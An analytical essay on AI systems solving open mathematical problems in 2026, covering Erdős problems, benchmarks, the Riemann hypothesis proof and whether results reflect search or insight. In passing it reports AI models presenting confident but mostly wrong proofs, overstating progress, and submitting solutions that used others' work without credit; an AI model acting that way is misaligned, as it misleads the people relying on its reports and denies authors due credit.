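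In a square grid of n points with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance in the same grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into 1. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and with a well-chosen number for each size of grid, the total grows slightly faster than n.

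Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Most mathematicians believed him. OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed δ.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

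The written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

### Repeating the result with a public model

The mathematician Xiao Ma then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, to produce the same disproof. In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel used this result to question what OpenAI had shown.

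Hoel accepted that the result was historic, but he objected to the suggestion that the new model was a step up from earlier ones. He said nobody could know that without controls, because OpenAI might have searched through all the open Erdős problems until the model solved one, this problem might have been unusually easy, or the company might have become better at prompting. He wanted AI companies to check whether existing models could reproduce each new discovery. Such a check is a comparison run, in which an earlier or differently trained model gets the same problem under the same conditions.

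In Hoel's paraphrase, Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model made discoveries of this kind easier. Hoel had read the transcript of Ma's session and thought the hints were minor. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel compared these hints to the magic feather in the film *Dumbo*, which the elephant turns out not to need. He wrote that, on the most sceptical reading, the new model had only managed without the hints.

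The hint about the disproof was useful, since most experts would have tried to prove the conjecture. But a user can supply such a hint without knowing the answer, by telling the model in one run that somebody has proved the conjecture and in another that somebody has disproved it. This only doubles the number of runs. Trying a handful of ideas instead of picking one multiplies that number by a few more. Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price had already found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems it treated as open. They got better results by presenting the problems as easier than they were.

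However, Ma's success also has a selection problem, because Hoel does not say how many attempts failed. The disproof was already public by then, and he does not say whether the model could search the web.

Even if the reproduction was fair, it counts against OpenAI's account of its progress, not against the claim that AI systems generalise. It would mean that one more system could solve the problem, and that AI systems had this ability earlier than the announcement suggested. Hoel also asked why many more problems were not being solved if public models were so close. Within five months, OpenAI had reported results on hundreds of problems.

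### Were the Erdős problems neglected or unusually suitable?

Many of the early AI successes were on Erdős problems, and sceptics can explain this in two ways. Mathematicians may have neglected the problems, in which case their age is weak evidence that they were hard. The problems may also particularly suit language models, and if so, solving them doesn't show much about how well the models would do in other kinds of mathematics.

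Many Erdős problems stayed open because few people had worked on them. Thomas Bloom launched his website of Erdős problems in 2023, and between January 2024 and August 2025 he changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", in some cases because an old proof had been found. Most of these changes came before many people were using AI on the list, so attention alone was enough to settle many problems. In Bloom's view, many of the problems that AI later solved were obscure, and their solutions slightly modified well-known techniques.

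In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom had labelled "open". They found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a second DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count only seven distinct problems among the nine, and judge that the agent unambiguously resolved four of them.

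But neglect cannot explain all of AI's successes. Bloom describes the unit distance problem and two others that AI has solved as famous in their fields, each the subject of numerous papers and partial results.

The suitability of certain problems for language models explains where the successes began better than it explains the later results. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. The October release, however, covered most broad areas of mathematics.

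### Sixty-eight hard problems on a fixed budget

Bloom had criticised using his website to measure AI progress because its problems vary so much in difficulty. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then built a benchmark from the problems Bloom considered most interesting and difficult. In August 2026, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the site. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had so far solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

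A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, and it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. The researchers tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

This is close to the comparison Hoel had asked for. Two successes against none would be weak evidence on their own, but the researchers ran Astra again on the two problems it had solved. It solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models had each failed at both problems. If each of those eight attempts had had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail only once in 256 times. At this budget, the newest model could solve two problems that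 the others probably could not.

Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five of the 68. One of these was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. Powers of 2, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For large n, mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. It found a disproof in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, so the problem does not count towards its benchmark score.

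These repeated runs help to separate luck from ability. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved at least once. The researchers made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. A few problems were therefore well within the model's reach, while most were beyond it at that price. If every problem had been equally unlikely to be solved, the successes would have been spread across many more of them.

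These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The requirement to write proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores, because a model may find an argument but run out of budget while formalising it. The unit distance proof is 1.2 million lines long, which suggests how expensive formalising can be.

### Problems with unpublished answers

The First Proof challenge uses solved but unpublished problems. Its organisers also choose the list in advance, ten problems at a time, so failures are as visible as successes.

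The organisers ran their own tests before the first round, in February 2026, and got weaker results than the entrants later did. According to the technology site The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but experts who read them found only two correct.

For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them, and they gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues note in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) that on three problems the argument differed from the contributor's, and that some solutions used other people's work with so little credit that it would count as plagiarism if a human had submitted them.

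In the third round, held in October 2026, five systems each had 24 hours and no human input. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls Astra repeatedly, solved nine. Between them, the systems solved all ten, ignoring poor exposition and missing citations. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, made major errors in every submission, so not all capable models have this ability.

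ProofCouncil solved two more problems than it had in the second round, and Astra solved two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's model in that round. With only ten problems, these differences could easily be due to chance, especially as the problems were new. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true solve rate between about 35% and 93%. The change in cost is more informative. Testing OpenAI's model cost $117 in the second round and $36 in the third.

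Astra's score here is also far above its 3% on Bloom's list. Somebody had already solved each First Proof problem during ordinary research, in at most 12 pages, and the models could write their proofs in prose. Everyone who had tried Bloom's problems had failed to solve them, and nobody knows how long the proofs are.

### A public list that keeps changing

Epoch AI also maintains a public collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 entries at the end of July 2026. A program can check proposed solutions to each problem. Even at the lowest of four levels of importance, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Epoch AI runs each new leading model four times on every problem.

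The collection does not give a simple solve rate, although it is meant to supply what Epoch AI calls a "denominator" for AI's successes. Epoch AI retires problems once they are solved and publishes no percentage scores. It roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. In June it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, according to the *FrontierMath* change log.

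The first problem in the collection that AI solved was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. They had tried to prove it several times. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian expected the solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That may have been the right decision, but if people lower their opinion of problems after AI solves them, even a fixed list will understate what AI can do.

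Another entry was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can easily check whether a grid meets this condition, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to three people and Claude.

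For a different problem, the researchers said they could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first counted the solution as human. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and updated several problems. A count of AI's successes therefore also depends on how one assigns credit.

The format favours problems that ask for a specific object. Dan Romik, a mathematician on the collection's editorial board, noted in a commentary for Epoch AI that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. He expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be fairly short and mostly to consist of counterexamples or rare objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within months and did not fit that description.

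### Conjectures drawn at random

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose problems at random. Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. They used language models to discard those that already had an answer, which left 1,924 conjectures. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. A stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, tried those it left unanswered, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the ones that still remained. Together they proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, answering 62.5% of the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol produced about two thirds of the answers, at a median cost of around a dollar per conjecture.

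Each of these answers was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that produced it, not by an expert. Of these, 84% passed, which would leave about 105 answers. The copy may miss the same errors as the original, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

Many of the answers also contributed little. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would try them as a matter of routine. One was a graph with a single point. Such examples often broke an unstated condition that whoever posed the conjecture had probably taken for granted. Some of the proofs followed easily from known results, and nine settled conjectures that a later paper had already resolved, though three of the nine used a different argument. The few counterexamples that Astra Pro found were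 more substantial, and the reviewing model classed five of the six as non-trivial modifications of known constructions.

Random sampling removes the bias towards successes, but some of the sampled conjectures may be open only because few people have tried to prove them. Mathematicians sometimes include a conjecture in a paper without having tried hard to prove it, and most of the sampled conjectures had been public for only a few months. The results are good evidence that models can often say something useful about a typical new conjecture, but they don't show how models would do on problems that have resisted specialists for decades.

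The table shows how much the solve rate depends on the list.

| Problems | Result | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 that OpenAI picked, by criteria it did not publish | About 234 fully solved | 6% | Leech and colleagues |
| Erdős problems with a formal statement | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Quanta Magazine |
| Erdős problems that Bloom judged hard and interesting | 2 of 68 | 3% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
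| Research problems with short unpublished proofs | 7 of 10 | 70% | First Proof |
| Random conjectures from recent papers | 125 of 200, without expert checks | 62.5% | Jenne and colleagues |

Differences between the models cannot explain this range, because GPT-6 Astra produced both the 3% and the 70%. There is therefore no single solve rate for "hard mathematical problems". The strongest model tested solved a high proportion of the problems that a specialist had solved in a few pages, but only a few percent of those that many specialists had failed to solve.

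### Whether the Riemann hypothesis escapes the objection

Selection is a weaker objection to the Riemann proof if, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, people had already named the problem as a warning sign.

People had named other problems too, but this hardly weakens the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute's list of Millennium Prize Problems has seven, and a longer list might have twenty. If a system without any general ability had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of twenty famous problems, its chance of solving at least one would still be only about 2%. Selection effects are large when there are very many attempts or when success is fairly likely anyway, and neither applies to a short list of the hardest problems in mathematics.

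The problem was named in advance, but nobody specified which model would try it, how much computing it could use or how much an expert could help. Anthropic has not said how many other famous problems its researchers tried with Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari describes Levent Alpöge as perhaps more adept than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari suspects that this reflects both skill and access to better models and more computing, but does not know how much each contributes. No comparison run has separated the two, so the proof is much better evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together than of what Claude could do alone.

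OpenAI had published its partial result on the zeros of the zeta function six weeks earlier. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined anyone would prove that result "without also getting RH". By then, the hypothesis was a more promising target than it had been when people named it. This makes the final step less surprising, but AI had also produced the partial result, so it takes little away from what AI achieved overall.

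Yudkowsky's argument therefore answers the charge that somebody chose the problem afterwards, but it does not establish what solving it indicates. People also named chess as a test of machine intelligence decades before a computer beat the world champion, and the program that won could only play chess. Claude can do many other things, but whether the ability behind the proof extends to other hard problems depends on how it found the proof and how it performs outside mathematics.

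## Whether the solutions come from search or from insight

One model can find a proof by trying thousands of routine ideas until something works, while another reaches the same proof by identifying early which idea is worth pursuing. The finished proof seldom shows which happened, but the difference affects which problems a model is likely to solve next.

### Why "good at counterexamples" is hard to define

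By August 2026, AI had solved several famous problems. Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the solutions were examples or counterexamples rather than proofs of general statements. OpenAI's model had constructed the first non-sofic group, a group that finite groups cannot approximate in a certain sense. AI had also disproved the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

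The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July, Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the result as a plain list of polynomials that a mathematician can check by hand. But the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki told the site that searching for such a counterexample takes real insight.

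Gowers found it surprisingly hard to define a counterexample, which complicates the conclusion that AI is good at finding them. The obvious definition is an object that refutes a statement of the form "every object of this type has this property". Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. This N refutes the statement that every number has a larger odd number that is not the sum of three primes. It is therefore a counterexample by the obvious definition, although any mathematician would call Vinogradov's result a theorem.

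Gluskin's 1981 result about normed spaces (roughly, ways of measuring length) has almost the same logical form. There is a constant c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional spaces at least cn apart by a standard measure of distance. Mathematicians regard this as an example. Gowers's explanation is that the difficulty for Gluskin lay in coming up with the two spaces, whereas Vinogradov had to show something about a number he did not choose.

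Mathematicians call an object a counterexample if they had good reason to think that no such object existed, but few experts had firmly believed that every group was sofic.

Proving general statements also involves a lot of searching for things that exist. To show that every object with property P has property Q, a mathematician may look for an intermediate property R that follows from P and implies Q. If AI were especially good at existence problems, it should therefore help with nearly all of mathematics. Gowers concluded that the models were probably good at something else, which happened to produce many examples.

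### Wide knowledge and many cheap attempts

His alternative starts from two strengths of the models that nobody disputes. They know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. They should therefore do well on problems best solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. People should have the advantage, for now, on problems that require thinking more deeply until the solution becomes clear.

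Gowers offered experts' reactions as tentative support. Once the experts' amazement wore off, they often felt that a suitable expert could have found the solution quite easily with the right small hint.

He also listed eight ways of finding an example. A model should be good at some of them, such as running through stock examples, or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Others require a sense of whether the work is making progress. One is to write down a guess that will fail, work out why it fails and repair it. Another is to try to prove that no example exists and see where the proof fails.

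Gowers calls this sense a "nose" for progress, and he doubted that the models had it yet. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly reported reducing his question to a much narrower one, but he was less impressed after five such reports had led to no obvious progress.

In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) describes a similar experience. He asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it produced a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to rescue them before replacing them with a better argument of his own.

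Gowers gave two reasons why the models might not easily acquire this judgement. They learn from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends, and they can do so much brute-force search that they are under little pressure to avoid dead ends. The first reason applies mainly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and Gowers says that people acquire much of their judgement by doing mathematics rather than by imitating others. The second reason is harder to dismiss. R1-Zero's training, for example, did not penalise wrong turns on the way to a correct answer.

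### How much good judgement saves

Suppose a proof takes twelve steps, with ten things to try at each step and only one route that works. There are a trillion (10¹²) possible routes. A program that checks one route a minute would need about 1.9 million years to try them all. If a good judge narrows the ten options at each step to the best two, only 4,096 (2¹²) routes remain, and the same program would check them all in under three days.

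Speed is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. A program that runs a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper if it has ten options at each step, or about ten steps deeper if it has two.

But the judge also has to keep the correct option. If the two options it keeps at each step include the correct one 95% of the time, the correct route has a 54% chance of surviving all twelve steps. At 80% per step, that chance falls to 7%. A searcher who discards too many options will miss solutions that a slower, less selective one would find.

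Real problems are more complicated than this, because they may have several proofs and a failed route can give information about the others. A language model also never searches completely blindly, because it gives some continuations a much higher probability than others. The dispute is over how good its judgement is. Gowers suggests that if it is poor, the models may have been using very inefficient methods all along, and their speed and knowledge may have hidden this inefficiency on the problems solved so far.

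Gowers would accept that the models had cleared this hurdle if they produced a proof that surprised him as much as the solution of the cap-set problem did in 2016. A cap set is a collection of points, each written as a list of n digits from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three points lie on a line. There are 3ⁿ points in all, and mathematicians wanted to know how large a cap set can be. The 2016 proof showed that it can have at most about 2.76ⁿ points, far below the previous bounds. Gowers had never thought of trying anything like the method, and a flurry of work followed as others learned what it could do. He would look for a proof that is hard to find by accident but seems natural in hindsight.

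He warned that even then a model might have found the idea in a human argument in its training data, so he would like to experiment on models shielded from the literature.

### Proving statements and originating concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written about when artificial general intelligence might arrive, is more interested in where mathematical concepts come from. He expects AI to make many gains where there is a lot to work out with existing concepts. He considers those gains weak evidence of general intelligence, but would consider it fairly strong evidence if a system originated mathematical concepts of its own.

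When asked later, he said that AI's first solutions to Erdős problems had changed his mind very little, though he had not studied them. He reasoned that a broad label such as "mathematical research" covers both easy and hard things. Programming, for example, includes building a routine web application and inventing a new algorithm, and a system that can do the first may be far from being able to do the second. Similarly, proving something that nobody has proved before is a much broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting.

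*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem for which much of the work lay outside the proof. Bessis considers the theorem, which is about objects called Garside categories, his second-best result. Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are even easier. Yet he says the creative process drained him. Presumably the hard part was seeing which preliminaries to set up, so a system given the definitions and the statement would have had little left to do.

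Pixton also noticed that in August the models seemed to have more trouble with open-ended problems, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, than with proving or disproving a given statement. Many of his own problems are open-ended.

Benson-Tilsen said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from the models' reasoning and build further theory on them. He added that even this might not settle the question, because some interesting new concepts could also turn out to be easy. The caution is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test, since he could say the same about any achievement after it happens.

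### What the October results changed

Gowers had reasoned that models were not yet better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI published results on 372 problems. After that, the lack of a flood could no longer support his conclusion. But the release did not show that AI was better at everything, since the model had failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

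The pattern of counterexamples also weakened. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, although Gowers's observation was about only the most famous results. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised almost all the major open problems in his field. Those he mentions include counterexamples, such as one to the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, and a complete proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture. According to this conjecture, every group of a certain computable kind fits inside a simple group with a finite description. Proving it requires showing that a suitable simple group exists in each case, so proving a theorem and finding examples can overlap.

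The partial result on the zeros of the zeta function was a general theorem, and so was the Riemann hypothesis, proved in November. So Gowers's remark that the models' best theorems were mostly not at the level of their best counterexamples was accurate in August but out of date by the end of the year. His explanation still holds, because he never attributed the pattern to a talent for counterexamples.

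Each result took about three hours of computing time, which is some evidence against pure brute force. A single agent evaluating one idea per second would get through about 10,800 in that time. That is enough to search every path through four steps with ten options each, but twelve such steps would have a trillion paths. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ideas the model evaluates. Still, either these problems needed very few hard choices or the model was discarding most of the bad options.

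GPT-6 Astra's repeated successes on a few hard Erdős problems are also evidence that its solutions are not rare strokes of luck. Luck could still matter within a run, because the model can fail many times before it succeeds.

Counting the dead ends in the models' reasoning would be a better test, but the companies keep most of that reasoning private. With its August results, OpenAI published a document in which the model, in words Willison quotes, "reconstructs how the proof came together" from unpublished reasoning. Such a reconstruction can leave out failed attempts, much as a published proof does.

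### Familiar tools in unexpected places

Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, was unusually well placed to judge where two of the October solutions came from. His favourite technique replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, a different part of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. OpenAI's model used the technique and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

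Someone could take the same facts as evidence that the model only recombined old ideas. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) divides the results up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. It argues that an expert in algebraic number theory would probably have disproved the unit distance conjecture if they had tried, but that such an expert had no particular reason to work on it. The essay still counts choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, but it finds no substantial new theory in the results.

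The hint that Gowers's experts had in mind may help more than it seems to. In the twelve-step example, a hint that settles three of the steps eliminates 999 out of every 1,000 routes. If an expert could have found a proof easily with the right hint, finding the hint may have been most of the difficulty. Models also read far more widely than any specialist, so they may come across such a hint without much judgement. Sauer's technique was in the literature, but probably few people working on those two problems had it in mind.

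AlphaEvolve, an openly search-based system, offers a rough comparison. It tried 67 mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the project, thought that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. Many of the October results went well beyond such small improvements.

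All of these experts knew that AI had produced the solutions when they judged them. This may have made some of them too impressed and others too eager to find a precedent.

### The Riemann proof against Gowers's test

The Riemann proof easily meets one part of Gowers's standard, since it went far beyond all earlier results. It may also meet his requirement of surprise. Claude's idea of a chain of √X theta lifts astonished Alpöge, who then asked what else the chain's length could have been. His reaction is close to what Gowers described, where a surprising idea seems natural afterwards.

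The other ingredients are more familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the argument, shows that the proof depends on one hard estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The steps from this estimate to the hypothesis are well understood. The estimate combines the theta lifts with Galois representations and bounds of a kind used in Iwasawa theory, both of which are established parts of number theory.

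The length of a proof when a model first finishes it is weak evidence of whether the model found it by brute force. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was enormously long, but much of that length seems to have been unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted that his figure of more than 250,000 pages for the prose version was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, and he expected most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary too. The Lean code was also drastically shortened within days.

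Gowers also wanted people to find other uses for the new method, which they must first understand. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the announcement, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao distinguishes between a result's first proof and its right proof, which mathematicians may find only later. By that standard it is too early to judge Claude's ideas. Even if they turn out to be beautiful, the proof cannot show that Claude had the judgement to choose the starting point by itself, because Alpöge chose it.

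The proof weakens one of Benson-Tilsen's arguments, his warning against drawing conclusions about the hardest problems in a category from the easier ones. That was a good reply to someone who cited minor Erdős problems, but the Riemann hypothesis was among the hardest problems of its kind. The proof doesn't affect his distinction between proofs and concepts, because mathematicians have not yet had time to find out whether long chains of theta lifts are useful elsewhere.

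### A five-page counterexample

The December result on the invariant subspace problem is much easier for people to examine. The problem concerns linear maps, also called operators. Rotating a plane by 90° moves every line through the origin. But if the coordinates can be complex numbers, the rotation sends (1, −i) to i times itself, so it keeps the line through the origin and that point in place. Every linear map on a complex space of finite dimension keeps at least one line through the origin in place.

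This can fail in infinitely many dimensions. The shift, which turns the sequence (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) into (0, a₁, a₂, …), keeps no line in place. But it sends every sequence that starts with 0 to another that starts with 0, so these sequences form an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the most natural kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

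Specialists had tried hard to answer this. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such subspaces, but only on the more general Banach spaces. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, then withdrew it because it had a gap. Enflo claimed the same answer in 2023. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no.

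Claude had help from another AI system's work. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, and it had a proof by 14 November. OpenAI's result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which are preserved by every operator that commutes with the given one (two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result). This condition is stricter than invariance, so an operator can have no hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones.

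OpenAI's operator does have ordinary invariant subspaces. The construction keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. If a projection P commutes with an operator T, then T(Px) = P(Tx) for every x. T therefore sends everything in the range of P back into that range, which makes the range an invariant subspace. Because it uses these projections, the construction can't solve the harder problem. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations.

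This looks a lot like one of the methods that Gowers thought required judgement, in which a mathematician works out what is wrong with a failed candidate and repairs it. But the paper gives only the dates and the result, and nine days is enough time for a great many failed repairs. The result is a counterexample that builds on a published construction, so it also fits his picture of wide knowledge and many attempts.

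People can at least follow the argument. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counts 3,753 lines of Lean code, which three separate checkers accepted. The audit also mentions a written explanation by the mathematician Cătălin Badea, and the title of that explanation calls Claude's method "the coupled-block construction". Naming a method and explaining it to others is a small first step towards what Benson-Tilsen said would surprise him, and the larger step is for mathematicians to use it in their own work.

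### Whether the difference matters

A theorem is equally true whether a model found it by search or by insight, so the method doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer. For that person, search may be better if it takes fewer resources.

The difference matters for forecasting. A system that relies on search will do well until problems require more steps than it can search through, and then its success rate will fall sharply. More computing power would help only a little. A system with good judgement could solve problems that require many more steps. Search with almost no judgement does not explain the results of late 2026 well, but those results also do not show that the models' judgement matches that of the best mathematicians. Astra's failures on most of the hard Erdős problems could mean that those problems require more steps than the model can manage, or only that about $300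 was too little to spend on them.

Some mathematicians doubt that human insight is anything special. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, writes that the evidence points "decisively away" from the idea that human creativity is inherently non-mechanical, and he expects AI to become at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If insight mostly means knowing which of the available options to try, then people and machines do the same thing with different degrees of skill. The Go program AlphaGo, whose Move 37 Yates compared with the Riemann proof, already combined search with this kind of insight. It searched through possible moves using networks trained to pick out the promising ones.

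New concepts are harder to fit into this account. Good judgement might reduce ten options to two, but a new concept adds an eleventh. For example, no choice among the real numbers solves x² + 1 = 0, however good the judgement behind it. Inventing a concept is arguably also a search, through possible definitions, and finding an intermediate property in a difficult proof may already involve some invention of this kind. If so, the line between proving and originating is less sharp than Benson-Tilsen suggests. But the two kinds of search get very different feedback. Lean can check a proof as soon as someone has written it, while mathematicians may need to use a definition for years to find out whether it was worth having.

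## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to other hard problems

Most hard problems are more like choosing a definition than checking a proof, because it takes time to learn whether an answer is good, and people may disagree about it. A company that changes its strategy may wait years to learn whether the change was right, and two historians may never agree on why a war began. If AI's skill in mathematics carries over to work like this, the results of 2026 are a good guide to what AI will do next; otherwise, they may be a guide only to mathematics and programming.

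### Why mathematics and programming may be special

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains the models' strengths by how much they can practise. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says that practice requires a model to be able to start again after each attempt and make a great many attempts, with an automatic process to reward the good ones. Mathematics meets all three conditions, but someone negotiating a ceasefire can't start again, gets few chances and has no agreed measure of success.

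In a longer version of the text, reposted by MarketNews, Karpathy says that skill at uncheckable tasks has to come from imitating people or from the "neural net magic of generalization". He thinks this is why models may be overtaking the best experts in mathematics and code while lagging in creative and strategic work. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* says that some areas, such as writing and consulting, lack a clean measure of success. It adds that OpenAI was rumoured in 2025 to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every field, but nothing concrete had come of it.

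Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, goes further than Karpathy. He predicts that within a few years, any solvable problem with five properties that make it easy to check will be solved. He also points out that a system like AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a single problem. Training on the test question is cheating in ordinary machine learning, but it is acceptable when the goal is to solve one valuable problem. A system could therefore make an important discovery without getting better at anything else. Overfitting doesn't explain most of OpenAI's October results, which a general model produced from single prompts.

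Mathematicians also write down more of their actual work than people in most other jobs do. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the programs in a model's training data are the work itself, whereas the text about most other jobs is only description, commentary and advice. He compares learning those jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Published proofs are more like programs, though they leave out the dead ends. So if models turn out to be worse at running a business than at proving theorems, the cause may be a lack of examples, which better grading alone would not fix.

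In considering how far AI will get beyond mathematics and code, Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how much training in the graded areas improves performance elsewhere. Only the second question is about transfer, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a new ability comes from transfer or from automatic grading in the new area. Her example is OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the system by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had helped the model learn quickly from a small number of them.

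### A ratio for measuring transfer

One way to put a number on the second question is to compare how much of the remaining gap a model closes on each kind of task:

transfer ratio = (share of the gap closed on hard-to-check tasks) / (share of the gap closed on checkable tasks).

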